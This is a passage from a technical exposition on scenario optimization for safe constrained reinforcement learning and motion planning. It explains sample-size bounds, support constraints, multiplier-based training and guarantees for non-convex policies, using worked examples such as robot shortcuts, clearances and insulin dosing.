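A policy that satisfies only the average constraint earns 0.9 more, but violates the constraint under the 0.8 hypothesis by a wide margin. Averaging lets low costs under one hypothesis offset excessive costs under another, although only one of the hypotheses can be true.

The random choice between routes is essential because a robot that always took the same route could satisfy all three hypotheses only by taking the detour, for a value of 6. Lindner and colleagues point out that in some constrained problems every optimal policy is random, whereas an unconstrained Markov decision process always has a deterministic optimal policy.

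### Why a limit on the mean is not a chance constraint

A policy can satisfy a limit on the posterior mean cost while violating the constraint under most hypotheses. If the shortcut costs 0.35 with probability 80% and nothing otherwise, a robot that always takes it has a mean cost of 0.28, which is within the budget, but violates the constraint with probability 80%. A policy can also satisfy a chance constraint while exceeding the budget on average. If the shortcut costs 20 with probability 4% and nothing otherwise, always taking it satisfies a chance constraint at ε = 0.05, but the mean cost is 0.8.

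When costs are nonnegative, a much stricter limit on the mean does give a chance constraint. By Markov's inequality, the violation probability is at most the mean cost divided by the budget b, so keeping the mean at or below εb keeps the violation probability at or below ε. In the shortcut example with ε = 0.05, this would lower the limit on the mean from 0.3 to 0.015 and allow the shortcut only 3% of the time, for a value of 6.12, compared with 7.5 when each hypothesis is enforced separately.

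Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, tested their method on a remote-controlled race car with uncertain dynamics that had to drive around a stack of tyres. The method limited the kinetic energy lost in collisions under every model in an ensemble of neural networks, and the car remained safe throughout training. A baseline that limited only the mean of the models' estimates lost more energy in collisions. The test was small, with three random seeds, but results were similar in simulated pendulum and cart-pole tasks, where enforcing the constraints on the mean dynamics model led to violations in both.

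Averaging the objective is less of a problem than averaging the constraints. A designer who is also unsure about the reward can maximize its posterior mean and still enforce the constraints separately for each sampled hypothesis.

### Adding constraints only when the policy breaks them

A linear program with all N scenarios can be very large. On a map with 10,000 states and five actions, ν has 50,000 entries. A scenario whose costs are nonzero almost everywhere therefore adds about 50,000 coefficients, and a thousand such scenarios add about 50 million.

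Most of these constraints have no effect on the solution, so it is often faster to add them as needed. Zhang, Peng and colleagues' SI-CRL algorithm solves the program with one constraint, adds the constraint that the solution violates most, and repeats until the largest violation is below a tolerance.

In the shortcut example, suppose the algorithm starts with the 0.2 hypothesis. It finds p = 1, which exceeds the budget by 0.2 under the 0.5 hypothesis and by 0.5 under the 0.8 hypothesis. It then adds the 0.8 hypothesis and finds p = 0.375, which satisfies all three constraints, so it never needs to add the 0.5 hypothesis to the program.

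SI-CRL is meant for a continuum of constraints, such as an underwater drone whose energy use must stay within its battery capacity at every possible temperature, salinity and current. Finding the worst constraint is then a difficult search, and the bound on the number of rounds grows exponentially with the number of uncertain parameters. In experiments, the algorithm was far more efficient than this bound suggests. A scenario program has only a finite list of constraints to check. *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2023) stacks the cost functions as rows of a matrix, so one multiplication by the occupancy measure gives the expected cost under every scenario. This check takes time proportional to N, and the loop ends after at most N rounds.

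With a tolerance of zero, the loop returns an exact solution of the full program, even if the last linear program contained only a few of the scenarios. This holds because the final check covers all N scenarios, so the designer can't skip it. With a positive tolerance, the solution is approximate and may slightly exceed some budgets.

If the transition rule is unknown, SI-CRL has another source of error, because it plans with the most favourable rule that the data allow. This ensures that the program has a solution, but it is an odd choice for safety. The resulting violations become small only with enough data.

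*Automatic scenario generation for efficient solution of robust optimal control problems* (2023) uses the same loop for control problems and notes that adding several violated scenarios at once may be faster. The loop can also add constraints that later ones make unnecessary. *Active Set methods for solving large sample average approximations* (2023) addresses a related problem where the solution may violate some of the samples. To handle unnecessary constraints, its method ends with a polishing step that tests whether removing or replacing a constraint improves the objective.

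### Removing redundant scenarios

Some scenarios are redundant and can be removed before solving. A random walk such as the one in BICRL often draws the same scenario more than once, and *Probability Distribution-free General Scenario Programming* (2021) notes that removing repeats leaves the solution unchanged. A scenario is also redundant if its costs are nowhere higher than another's and its budget is no smaller. In the shortcut example, the 0.8 hypothesis makes the other two redundant in this way. Comparing every pair of scenarios takes time proportional to N², so for large samples it may take more time than it saves.

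A support constraint is a scenario whose removal would change the solution. Picallo and Dörfler (2019), in *Sieving out Unnecessary Constraints in Scenario Optimization*, recall that a convex problem with d decision variables has at most d support constraints, and it may have far fewer. In one of their examples, the solution must lie inside a sphere of uncertain radius. That problem has 30 variables and 923 scenarios, but the smallest sphere is the only support constraint.

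For the occupancy-measure program, the flow equations leave d = |S|(|A| − 1) free variables, where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. On the map above, d is 40,000, so the limit of d is too large to be informative for a sample of a thousand, although d also appears in the formula for the required N.

The direct way to find the support constraints is to delete each scenario in turn and solve again, which means solving N more problems. *An incremental scenario approach for building energy management with uncertain occupancy* (2019) gives the quicker method of looking for nonzero dual variables, which works for non-degenerate problems. A dual variable, or Lagrange multiplier, is the rate at which the optimal value rises when one constraint is loosened slightly. In the shortcut example, raising the budget from 0.30 to 0.31 under the 0.8 hypothesis would raise the use of the shortcut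 to 38.75% and the value by 0.05. That constraint's multiplier is therefore 5, and the other two constraints have multipliers of zero.

This method can fail if the sample contains duplicates. If the 0.8 hypothesis is drawn twice, deleting either copy does not change the solution, so neither is a support constraint. A solver will still give at least one of them a nonzero multiplier.

Picallo and Dörfler show how to discard a scenario that does affect the solution and still have a guarantee, but each discarded scenario raises the bound on the violation probability.

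### One multiplier per scenario

A robot with camera images as its state has far too many states for an occupancy measure, so its policy is usually a neural network. Training then works with a penalized objective. Let J_i(π) be the expected cost under scenario i. Each scenario gets a multiplier λ_i ≥ 0, and the agent maximizes

expected reward − Σ_i λ_i ( J_i(π) − b_i )

Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, give the basic algorithm for one constraint. It trains a policy with the current multiplier, adjusts the multiplier and repeats. With N scenarios, the adjustment for each is

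λ_i ← max { 0, λ_i + η ( J_i(π) − b_i ) }

where η is a step size. The multiplier grows while the policy exceeds the budget and shrinks while it has room to spare.

The shortcut example shows why the algorithm returns a random choice among all the policies it has trained. When only the 0.8 hypothesis has a positive multiplier, the shortcut is worth 10 − 0.8λ. The best policy always takes the shortcut when λ is below 5 and always takes the detour when λ is above 5. The multiplier settles near 5, and the policy keeps switching between the two. Over many rounds, it takes the shortcut about 37.5% of the time, so the random choice is close to the right answer, but the last policy alone is either unsafe or needlessly cautious.

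The mixture is also only approximately safe. With a step size of 1 and exact training in each round, its expected cost under the 0.8 hypothesis is about 0.35 after 100 rounds and 0.305 after 1,000. If no policy satisfies all the scenarios, some multipliers grow without limit.

Kim and colleagues note that solving constrained problems this way is often unstable. The plain update sets the multiplier using only the accumulated violation, whereas their PID controller also responds to the current violation and its trend.

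When the hypotheses differ only in their costs, adding scenarios requires no new runs, because the agent can score the same recorded runs under each cost function. The multipliers then combine the N costs into one penalty, much as *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) combines several cost constraints into a single training signal. When the hypotheses concern the dynamics, each one needs its own simulated runs.

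Vignola and colleagues face this situation, and they keep the number of models small. With Gaussian processes, they used 30 sampled models and a fixed penalty for exceeding the budget. A fixed penalty enforces the constraints only if it is large enough. In the shortcut example, the robot would take the shortcut 60% of the time with a penalty of 4 per unit of excess under each hypothesis, and the correct 37.5% of the time with any penalty above 5. The designer rarely knows this threshold in advance.

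The neural version has five models and adjusts its multipliers during training. A single network estimates the cost for all five, taking the model's number as an extra input. Five models worked well in the experiments but would be very few for a scenario guarantee. In the clearance example, five independent draws all miss the 5% level with probability 0.95⁵, or 77%.

SI-CPO, the second algorithm of Zhang, Peng and colleagues, uses no multipliers. At each step it finds the constraint that the current policy violates most. If the violation is within a tolerance, the algorithm updates the policy to increase the reward. Otherwise, it updates the policy to reduce the cost in that constraint. It returns a policy chosen at random from the steps where the violation was within the tolerance. According to their bounds, halving the permitted error takes about four times as many steps and sixteen times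 as many interactions with the environment, provided the network can represent good policies.

All these training methods solve the scenario program only approximately. The sample-size theorems for convex problems assume an exact solution, so neural policies need separate certificates.

### Planning a trajectory around sampled obstacles

Robots with known dynamics often plan a trajectory directly instead of learning a policy. This is difficult because the space around an obstacle isn't convex. The robot may pass on the left or on the right, but the average of the two paths goes through the obstacle.

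Mixed-integer programming handles obstacle avoidance with binary variables that record which side of each obstacle the robot is on at each time step. *Safe Motion Planning against Multimodal Distributions based on a Scenario Approach* (2021) shows that with L sides per obstacle, T time steps, O obstacles and N samples, the scenario problem has LTO binary variables and LTON constraints. For four sides, 20 steps, three obstacles and 500 samples, that is 240 binary variables and 120,000 constraints.

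The number of binary variables doesn't grow with N because all samples of an obstacle share the same ones, so the robot must be on the same side of every sample at a given time. If half the samples put the obstacle on the left of the road and half on the right, the robot can't drive between them. The same paper groups the samples into clusters and gives each cluster its own binary variables. With two clusters per obstacle, the example would have 480 binary variables but only 480 constraints. In a simulated lane change, the clustered plan was less conservative than the basic one.

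A mixed-integer solver that runs to completion finds the best plan, but the problem is NP-hard. *ADMM-based Continuous Trajectory Optimization in Graphs of Convex Sets* (2026) describes this as a barrier to using the method beyond small instances.

Nonlinear programming, the common alternative, starts from an initial trajectory and improves it step by step. It can handle complicated dynamics but may stop at a local optimum, such as a path around the worse side of an obstacle. *Scenario-Based Trajectory Optimization in Uncertain Dynamic Environments* (2021) uses this method to plan among moving obstacles, with a separate chance constraint for each stage of the trajectory. This is weaker than a limit for the whole plan. If each of 20 stages may fail with probability 1%, the whole plan may fail with probability up to 20%.

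Lefringhausen, Springer and Hirche (2025), in *Learning Dynamics from Infrequent Output Measurements for Uncertainty-Aware Optimal Control*, combined nonlinear programming with posterior samples from Markov chain Monte Carlo. They planned six hours of insulin delivery for simulated patients with type 1 diabetes, aiming to keep blood glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL. For each patient, they drew 100 hypotheses about the patient's metabolism and current state, given 200 noisy glucose readings. They looked for the one insulin schedule that would keep glucose within those limits under all 100 hypotheses and minimize the average objective value.

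The schedules kept all 100 simulated patients within the limits. A planner with a single model violated them for 44 patients and had almost twice the average cost. Enforcing many scenarios explains only part of this difference, because the single model used typical values from the prior instead of parameters estimated for each patient. The simulation also drew its patients from the prior that the sampler assumed.

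The number of variables and constraints in their program grows linearly with the number of samples, because each hypothesis has its own glucose trajectory. The program checks the limits only at discrete times, so glucose could exceed them between those times even under a sampled hypothesis. A finer time grid reduces this risk but enlarges the program.

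## How many samples are enough when the problem is convex

An exact solution to a scenario program is the best decision for the sampled hypotheses, but the sample may be too small to represent the posterior. For convex problems, the designer can calculate a sufficient sample size N from the risk level ε, the confidence parameter β and the number of decision variables d.

### One decision variable

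In the clearance example, the solution misses the 5% level only if every draw falls below 2.49 m. At any other risk level ε, the same holds for the clearance q that has a violation probability of exactly ε. Each draw is below q with probability 1 − ε, so for N independent draws

P^N { V(x_N) > ε } = (1 − ε)^N

To keep this probability at or below β, the designer needs N ≥ ln β / ln(1 − ε). For ε = 5% and β = 0.001 the right-hand side is 134.7, so 135 draws are enough.

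The same result holds for any continuous posterior, not just a normal one. The value of q depends on the posterior, but a draw still falls below it with probability 1 − ε. If θ is discrete, there may be no clearance with a violation probability of exactly ε. The same argument then shows that the probability of a bad sample is at most (1 − ε)^N.

### Why at most d scenarios determine the solution

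The calculation was easy because one scenario, the largest θ, determined the solution. With d decision variables, up to d scenarios can jointly determine the solution. In a linear program with two variables, for instance, the optimum usually lies at a corner where two constraints meet, and removing either one lets the solution move along the other.

Schildbach, Fagiano and Morari (2017), in *Randomized Solutions to Convex Programs with Multiple Chance Constraints*, give a short geometric argument for the limit of d support constraints. Suppose a feasible problem had d + 1 support constraints. Deleting one of them and solving again gives a solution that is better than the original solution x_N and breaks the deleted constraint but no other. Repeating this for each support constraint gives d + 1 new solutions, which together with x_N make d + 2 points.

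By Radon's theorem, any d + 2 points in d-dimensional space can be split into two groups that share a weighted average, z. On a line, for example, the middle of three points is a weighted average of the outer two. Each new solution breaks only its own deleted constraint, so the points in each group satisfy all the constraints deleted for the other group. By convexity, an average of points that satisfy a constraint also satisfies it. Since z is an average of both groups, it satisfies every constraint. One of the groups doesn't contain x_N, so all its points are better than x_N, and so is their average z. But x_N was the best point that satisfied every constraint, so the assumption of d + 1 support constraints is false.

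### The average violation probability

This limit leads directly to a bound on the average of V. Imagine drawing N + 1 scenarios and setting one aside at random. The solution computed from the other N breaks the one set aside only if that scenario is a support constraint of the program with all N + 1. At most d of the N + 1 scenarios are support constraints, and each scenario is equally likely to be the one set aside, so

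E[ V(x_N) ] ≤ d / (N + 1)

With one variable and 135 draws, the average violation probability is 1/136, or 0.7%.

The average gives only a weak bound on the probability of an unlucky sample. By Markov's inequality, V exceeds ε with probability at most d / (ε(N + 1)), so N ≥ d/(εβ) − 1 is enough. Calafiore and Campi obtained this bound in 2005. It requires a hundred million scenarios for d = 5, ε = 5% and β = 10⁻⁶, because N grows in proportion to 1/β. Their 2006 paper improved the bound on the probability to C(N, d)(1 − ε)^(N−d), where C(N, d) is the number of ways to choose d scenarios out of N. With this bound, the required N grows only logarithmically in 1/β.

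### The general bound

Campi and Garatti, in *The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Uncertain Convex Programs* (2008), proved the best possible bound that depends only on N, d and ε:

P^N { V(x_N) > ε } ≤ Σ_{i=0}^{d−1} C(N, i) ε^i (1 − ε)^(N−i)

The right-hand side is the probability of getting fewer than d heads in N tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability ε. For d = 1 it reduces to (1 − ε)^N.

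The theorem assumes that the scenarios are independent draws from the distribution that defines V, and that each hypothesis allows a closed convex set of decisions. The objective must be linear, but adding a decision variable can turn any convex objective into a linear one. Every sampled program must have a solution and a feasible set with nonempty interior. If a program has several optimal solutions, a fixed rule must choose among them, such as taking the one closest to the origin.

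The proof begins with fully supported problems, which have exactly d support constraints with probability one. Suppose the designer draws m ≥ d scenarios. One group of d scenarios supports the solution, and by symmetry each of the C(m, d) groups is equally likely to be that group. The first d scenarios therefore support the solution with probability 1/C(m, d).

There is a second way to calculate this probability. Solve the program with only the first d scenarios, and let v be the violation probability of the result. These d scenarios support the full program if their solution also satisfies the other m − d scenarios, which happens with probability (1 − v)^(m−d). If F is the distribution of v over random draws, then

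C(m, d) ∫ (1 − v)^(m−d) dF(v) = 1 for every m ≥ d

Only one distribution solves all these equations, F(v) = v^d. In the clearance example, this means that the violation probability of a single draw is uniform between 0 and 1, as it is for any continuous posterior. For a program with N scenarios, adding up the cases in which v exceeds ε gives

P^N { V(x_N) > ε } = C(N, d) ∫_ε^1 (1 − v)^(N−d) d v^(d−1) dv

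and repeated integration by parts turns this into the sum in the theorem. For fully supported problems the bound is therefore an equality.

Other problems sometimes have fewer than d support constraints. For these, Campi and Garatti enlarge the solution from a point to a ball, which grows until it touches d constraints. The ball violates at least as many hypotheses as its centre, and the argument for fully supported problems applies to it. In degenerate cases, where constraints coincide at the ball's edge, Campi and Garatti shift each constraint by a small random amount and then let the shifts go to zero. Calafiore's *Random Convex Programs* (2010) gives another proof, which assigns each scenario a random label and uses the labels to add scenarios to the support set until it reaches a fixed size.

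Campi and Garatti illustrate the difference between the two types of problem with 1,650 random points in a plane. The narrowest strip (measured vertically) that contains all the points has three free parameters and is fully supported. It misses more than 1% of the underlying distribution with probability about 10⁻⁵, and this figure is exact apart from rounding. The smallest circle around the points also has three parameters, but two distant points alone can determine it, so 10⁻⁵ is only an upper limit. The 2006 bound gives 48.4 for both shapes, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1.

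### When the sampled constraints can conflict

Assuming that every sampled program has a solution is a strong assumption for learned constraints. Campi and Garatti remarked that, without it, the same formula still bounds the probability of finding a solution with V above ε. Calafiore showed that this is wrong if the sampled constraints can contradict each other. His counterexample has one variable and two equally likely rules, x ≥ 1 and −2 ≤ x ≤ −1. With two draws, the program is infeasible half the time. Otherwise both draws give the same rule, and the solution violates the other one, so V is 0.5. At ε = 0.4, the probability of finding a solution with V above ε is therefore 0.5, which exceeds the formula's bound of (1 − ε)² = 0.36.

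The formula fails here because an infeasible problem can have d + 1 support constraints. Calafiore's corrected bound has the same terms, but the sum runs to d instead of d − 1, which gives 0.84 in the counterexample. The correction is equivalent to adding one decision variable. For d = 1, ε = 5% and β = 10⁻⁶, it raises the required sample size from 270 to 326, and for large d the difference is negligible. The corrected bound applies only when the solver finds a solution.

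### From the bound to a sample size

The sum decreases as N grows, so a computer can search for the smallest sufficient N in a fraction of a second. A formula shows more clearly what N depends on. Alamo, Tempo and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized methods for design of uncertain systems*, derive one by multiplying the i-th term of the sum by a^(d−1−i) for some a > 1. No term becomes smaller, and the binomial theorem then gives

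Σ_{i=0}^{d−1} C(N, i) ε^i (1 − ε)^(N−i) ≤ a^(d−1) (1 − ε + ε/a)^N ≤ a^(d−1) exp( −Nε(a − 1)/a )

Choosing a = e and requiring the last expression to be at most β gives

N ≥ (1/ε) · e/(e − 1) · ( ln(1/β) + d − 1 )

The factor e/(e − 1) is about 1.58. Alamo and colleagues also give a second formula, which is tighter when d is large:

N ≥ (1/ε) ( d − 1 + ln(1/β) + √(2(d − 1) ln(1/β)) )

The table compares the two formulas with the exact sum for ε = 5% and β = 10⁻⁶. The last column gives the mean bound d/(N + 1), using the N from the exact sum.

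| Decision variables d | N from exact sum | N from first formula | N from second formula | Average V at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 270 | 438 | 277 | 0.4% |
| 5 | 459 | 564 | 567 | 1.1% |
| 100 | about 3,070 | 3,570 | 3,303 | 3.3% |
| 300 | about 7,750 | 9,898 | 8,075 | 3.9% |

Both formulas are safe, but for d = 300 the first requires over 2,000 more scenarios than necessary. Evaluating the sum is worthwhile when drawing a scenario takes a lot of computation.

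For d = 10 and β = 10⁻⁵, Campi and Garatti calculate that N rises from 285 at ε = 10% to 2,942 at 1% and 29,513 at 0.1%. With one variable and ε = 5%, reducing β from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁶ only doubles N, from 135 to 270.

### The occupancy-measure program

The linear program over visits has d = |S|(|A| − 1) free dimensions, or 300 for a grid with 100 states and four actions. At ε = 5% and β = 10⁻⁶, the designer needs about 7,750 sampled cost functions. A modern solver can easily handle a linear program with 7,750 cost constraints, but drawing the samples may be slow. If a random walk over maps takes one second per step and needs 100 steps between nearly independent draws, 7,750 draws take nine days. The earlier map with 10,000 states, where d is 40,000, needs roughly 820,000 samples.

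Hard constraints don't quite fit the theorem's assumptions. A zero budget forces the occupancy of every forbidden cell to be exactly zero, so the feasible set has no interior. The same map may also appear twice in the sample. Calafiore points out that a perturbation method can handle such degenerate cases without changing the result when the random constraints are linear. The occupancy program's constraints are linear, so the bound still applies.

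Often the hypotheses can't push the solution in all 300 directions. Suppose that they differ only in how they weight k known features, such as time spent near people or on wet floor. If φ_j(s, a) is the value of feature j and w_j is its weight under a given hypothesis, the constraint is

Σ_j w_j F_j ≤ (1 − γ) b, where F_j = Σ_{s,a} ν(s, a) φ_j(s, a)

The constraint depends on the policy only through the k totals F_1, …, F_k, so two policies with the same totals satisfy the same hypotheses even if they take different routes.

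Schildbach and colleagues define the support rank of a random constraint as the number of directions it can restrict. They apply Radon's theorem in the smaller space to prove that the constraint contributes at most that many support constraints, so the support rank can replace d in the scenario theorem. With five features, N falls from about 7,750 to 459, and it stays at 459 if the map grows to 10,000 states. The budget b may differ between hypotheses without raising the rank. If the cost function is known and only the budget is uncertain, the rank is 1 and 270 draws are enough, since only the smallest sampled budget matters.

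N can be smaller even when every cell can have its own cost. In BICRL, a hypothesis labels states, and the cost of being in a state does not depend on the action. The features are then the 100 states, so the support rank is at most 100 and N is about 3,070, less than half the number for costs that vary freely by state and action.

If the unknown constraint has several parts, Schildbach and colleagues allow the designer to sample each part separately, with its own risk level and support rank. For example, an uncertain map might need 3,070 draws and an uncertain energy budget only 270. But each part has its own 5% limit, so the probability of violating at least one could be as high as 10%.

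### How cautious the solution is

The bound is exact for the clearance example because the problem is fully supported, but the scenario solution is still usually much more cautious than the chance constraint requires. With 135 draws, the median violation probability is 1 − 2^(−1/135), or 0.51%, about a tenth of the permitted 5%. The median clearance is 2.77 m, although 2.49 m would be enough, so the typical margin above the posterior mean is 56% larger than necessary. The clearance also varies between samples of 135 draws, and 90% of them give a value between 2.60 m and 3.01 m.

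The designer needs a sample large enough that even an unlucky one meets the 5% limit, so a typical sample meets it by a wide margin. A smaller β increases both N and this margin.

| Confidence parameter β | N | Median V | Median clearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 59 | 1.2% | 2.68 m |
| 0.001 | 135 | 0.51% | 2.77 m |
| 10⁻⁶ | 270 | 0.26% | 2.84 m |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 449 | 0.15% | 2.89 m |

The extra caution is modest here because the normal posterior has a thin tail. With a heavy-tailed posterior, the largest of 449 draws could be far above the value the designer needs. Drawing more scenarios and discarding some of the most restrictive ones brings the solution closer to the exact answer.

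In fully supported problems with many variables, the average violation probability is closer to ε, as the last column of the earlier table shows. But a high-dimensional program with few support constraints can be extremely conservative. Suppose a designer with five features overlooks the support rank and draws 7,750 scenarios. The average violation probability is then at most 5/7,751, or 0.06%, although the designer would accept 5%. The unnecessary scenarios make the policy worse and increase the computation time.

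### Counting the support constraints afterwards

The support rank helps only if the designer can identify it in advance. Campi and Garatti (2018), in *Wait-and-judge scenario optimization*, show how to use the number of support constraints in the solved program instead. If there are k of them, the designer finds the number t between 0 and 1 that satisfies

β/(N + 1) · Σ_{m=k}^{N} C(m, k) t^(m−k) = C(N, k) t^(N−k)

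and takes ε(k) = 1 − t as the risk level. The probability that V exceeds the stated ε(k) is then at most β. The number of variables d does not appear in this equation.

Campi and Garatti show that replacing d with k in the earlier theorem is invalid, because a problem with k support constraints in one sample might have had more in another, and the confidence statement has to cover all samples. The correction needed to account for this is small. In one example, they drew 1,000 points in 100 dimensions and computed the smallest sphere around them. The program had 101 variables but only 28 support constraints. For β = 10⁻⁶, the earlier theorem with d = 101 gives a risk level of 15.17%, while counting the support constraints after solving gives 6.71%. If the designer had known in advance that there would always be 28, the level would have been 5.97%. The true violation probability was 3.67%.

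The savings could be even larger for the grid with 300 free dimensions. With 1,000 scenarios and β = 10⁻⁶, the theorem based on d guarantees only that the risk is at most 37%. If the solved program has five support constraints, the new bound is 2.9%. With five support constraints, 574 scenarios are enough to reach 5%. The designer would have needed 459 if the support rank had been known, and 7,750 using d. The clearance example gains nothing because it always has one support constraint.

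The designer can't choose k, so a sample of 574 might give a risk level above 5%. They can then draw more scenarios and try again until the risk level is low enough, but each attempt is another chance for an unlucky sample, so the designer has to divide β among the planned attempts. With ten attempts and an overall β of 10⁻⁶, each would use 10⁻⁷, which increases N only slightly.

A more serious limitation is that the method assumes non-degeneracy, meaning that the support constraints alone give the same solution as the full sample. Repeated draws of a decisive map break this assumption and make the count too low, because no copy counts as a support constraint. Garatti and Campi (2019), in *Risk and complexity in scenario optimization*, give a version of the upper bound that applies when every constraint that holds with equality at the solution is also a support constraint, which the designer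 can check on the sample at hand. Two copies of a decisive map fail this check, so the designer at least knows not to rely on the count.

The same paper adds a lower bound on V under the non-degeneracy assumption. One of its simulations is equivalent to the clearance example with 400 clearances. Each of 1,000 scenarios sets a minimum for each clearance, and the solution uses the largest minimum for each. Garatti and Campi repeated this 100,000 times for each of two distributions. A scenario with generally high minimums could determine many of the clearances by itself, so the number of support constraints varied widely. The violation probability varied with this number, and for both distributions the pairs of values were concentrated in the narrow band that the theory predicts.

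For large samples the band narrows around a simple estimate, k/N. Garatti and Campi prove in *On the consistency of the risk evaluation in the scenario approach* (2021) that V approaches k/N, with an error that shrinks at nearly the rate of 1/√N. In the sphere example k/N is 2.8%, below the true 3.67%, so using this estimate without the upper bound would be unwise. It is still useful for spotting excessive caution. A designer who accepts a 5% risk and finds five support constraints among 7,750 scenarios can see that the policy is much stricter than necessary.

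### Very small risk levels

None of these refinements removes the factor 1/ε. For a risk level of one in a million and β = 0.001, even the clearance example takes 6.9 million draws. In 2026, Choi and colleagues proposed a method for such rare violations. It scales the decision in the sampled constraints so that a moderate sample can replace a much larger one.

In the clearance example, a designer who knows the tail is normal could estimate the margin above the mean at the 5% level from a few hundred draws, then multiply it by 2.9 to get the margin at one in a million. If the tail were heavier than normal, that clearance would be too small. Scaling therefore requires assumptions about the tail that the distribution-free theorem does not. For a learned posterior, the tail depends heavily on the prior and the assumed model of the expert.

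## Guarantees for neural-network and other non-convex policies

The sample sizes for convex problems depend on the fact that, with d decision variables, at most d scenarios determine the solution. This limit does not hold for neural-network policies, or for trajectories that can pass an obstacle on either side. The designer can still get a guarantee from the training scenarios by restricting the choice to a fixed list of policies or by counting the scenarios that determined the result. Testing the finished policy on new posterior samples also gives a guarantee and is usually simpler.

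### Why the dimension bound fails

Suppose a robot must park as close to a door as possible, in one of 10,000 spots along a wall. Each hypothesis is a complete map of which spots are forbidden, where each spot is forbidden independently with probability one half. The decision is a single number, but the allowed spots are scattered along the wall, so they don't form a convex set.

The designer draws ten maps. A given spot is allowed on all ten with probability 1/1,024, so about ten spots remain, and the robot takes the nearest. This spot satisfies every scenario, but a new map forbids it with probability one half, just like any other spot. With d = 1, the convex formula would give a probability of 0.51^10, or 0.12%, that the violation probability exceeds 49%. The actual probability is over 99.9%.

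The proof that at most d scenarios matter assumed that the average of acceptable decisions is also acceptable. It does not apply here because the average of two allowed spots may be forbidden. Deleting any one of the ten maps changes the robot's choice with probability one half, so on average five maps are support constraints instead of one. Campi, Garatti and Ramponi (2018), in *A general scenario theory for non-convex optimization and decision making*, sketch a non-convex program in which all six constraints are support constraints.

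If a problem has c continuous and b integer variables and is convex apart from the integer ones, at most (c + 1)2^b − 1 scenarios are needed to reproduce the solution. This limit is of little use for the trajectory planner with 240 binary variables, because it exceeds 10^72.

### A fixed list of policies

The parking spot passed the test only because the robot had so many spots to choose from. If the designer fixes a list of M candidate policies before drawing any scenarios, they can correct for this. A policy with a violation probability above ε satisfies all N scenarios with probability below (1 − ε)^N. The probability that at least one such policy on the list passes is therefore at most

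M (1 − ε)^N ≤ M e^(−εN)

which is no more than β if

N ≥ ln(M/β) / ε

For the 10,000 parking spots, with ε = 5% and β = 0.001, this gives 323 maps. These maps would almost certainly rule out every spot, which is correct because none is acceptable.

The argument doesn't use convexity, and the designer may choose among the passing policies however they like. The number of scenarios N grows only with the logarithm of the number of policies M, so a list of a million policies needs 415 scenarios. This suits a designer who already has a library of policies trained without these scenarios.

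In principle the bound also covers neural networks, because a computer can represent only finitely many of them. But M must count every network that training could have produced. With 10,000 weights of 32 bits each, M is 2^320,000, and the designer would need about 4.4 million scenarios. A million weights would require over 440 million.

### Counting the scenarios that reproduce the policy

Campi, Garatti and Ramponi's theory is based on the result of training rather than the number of possible results. It applies to any fixed rule that turns a list of scenarios into a policy satisfying all of them, even if the policy is not optimal. After applying the rule to all N scenarios, the designer looks for a smaller group of k scenarios from which the rule produces the same policy.

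The proof resembles the one for a fixed list. The policy computed from, say, the first k scenarios doesn't depend on the other N − k, so these act as a test. If its violation probability is above some level ε(k), it passes the test with probability at most (1 − ε(k))^(N−k). There are C(N, k) groups of k scenarios, so the probability that the final policy's violation probability exceeds the stated level is at most

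Σ_{k=0}^{N−1} C(N, k) (1 − ε(k))^(N−k)

Setting this sum to β and dividing β equally among its N terms gives

ε(k) = 1 − ( β / (N · C(N, k)) )^(1/(N−k))

For N = 1,000, k = 10 and β = 10⁻⁶, the bound is 7.3%. As with support constraints, the designer learns k only after computing the policy.

One of the paper's examples is a control problem with eight inputs, each an integer from −5 to 5. The goal is to bring an uncertain system as close to the origin as possible under all 1,000 sampled models. The general limit for integer problems allows up to 511 relevant scenarios, too many for a useful bound. Campi and colleagues found that three scenarios were enough to reproduce the solution, which gives a bound of 3.9%. In 100 repetitions, this number was always between 3 and 7.

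The fixed-list argument would have done slightly better here. There are 11^8, or about 214 million, input sequences, and finding the largest deviation from the origin for each one is a convex problem with one variable. Adding up the failure probabilities over all the sequences gives a bound of 3.2% without the need to find k.

### A tighter bound for consistent rules

*Non-convex scenario optimization* (Garatti and Campi, 2024) gives a much better bound for consistent rules. A rule is consistent if the order of the scenarios does not matter, adding scenarios that the policy already satisfies leaves the policy unchanged, and adding one that it violates changes it. Exact optimization with a fixed way of breaking ties meets these conditions, whether or not the problem is convex.

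The new bound uses essentially the same equation as the bound based on the number of support constraints in convex problems. It doesn't assume non-degeneracy, so it also allows repeated draws. If a decisive map appears twice in the sample, the designer keeps one copy in the group of k and ignores the other.

For N = 1,000 and β = 10⁻⁶, the two bounds are:

| Scenarios that reproduce the policy, k | Bound for any rule (2018) | Bound for consistent rules (2024) |
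|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.9% | 2.5% |
| 10 | 7.3% | 3.8% |
| 50 | 20.4% | 9.8% |
| 100 | 31.7% | 16.1% |

In *Preferent Compression Bounds Are Tight*, Paccagnan and Tirlea (2026) construct selection rules for which the 2024 bound fails with a probability arbitrarily close to β. A tighter bound would therefore need further assumptions about the problem.

Knowing in advance that k is small does not make the convex formula valid either. Garatti and Campi give an example in which two scenarios always suffice to reproduce the solution. The hypotheses belong to two equally likely families, and two are drawn. If both come from the same family, the solution satisfies every hypothesis. If they come from different families, it violates every hypothesis outside the sample. The violation probability is 100% half the time, but the convex formula with d = 2 would give only a 19% chance that it exceeds 90%.

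### Why k is hard to find for a neural network

The usual way to find k is to remove the scenarios one at a time, recompute the policy after each removal, and put a scenario back only if removing it changed the policy. If training a network takes an hour, checking 1,000 scenarios takes about six weeks.

The result would probably be useless anyway. Even with a fixed random seed, training on 999 scenarios rarely gives exactly the same weights as training on 1,000, because every scenario can influence the updates. The search would then be unable to remove any scenarios, so k = N and the bound is 100%. The consistency conditions also fail, because adding a scenario that the network already satisfies still changes its weights.

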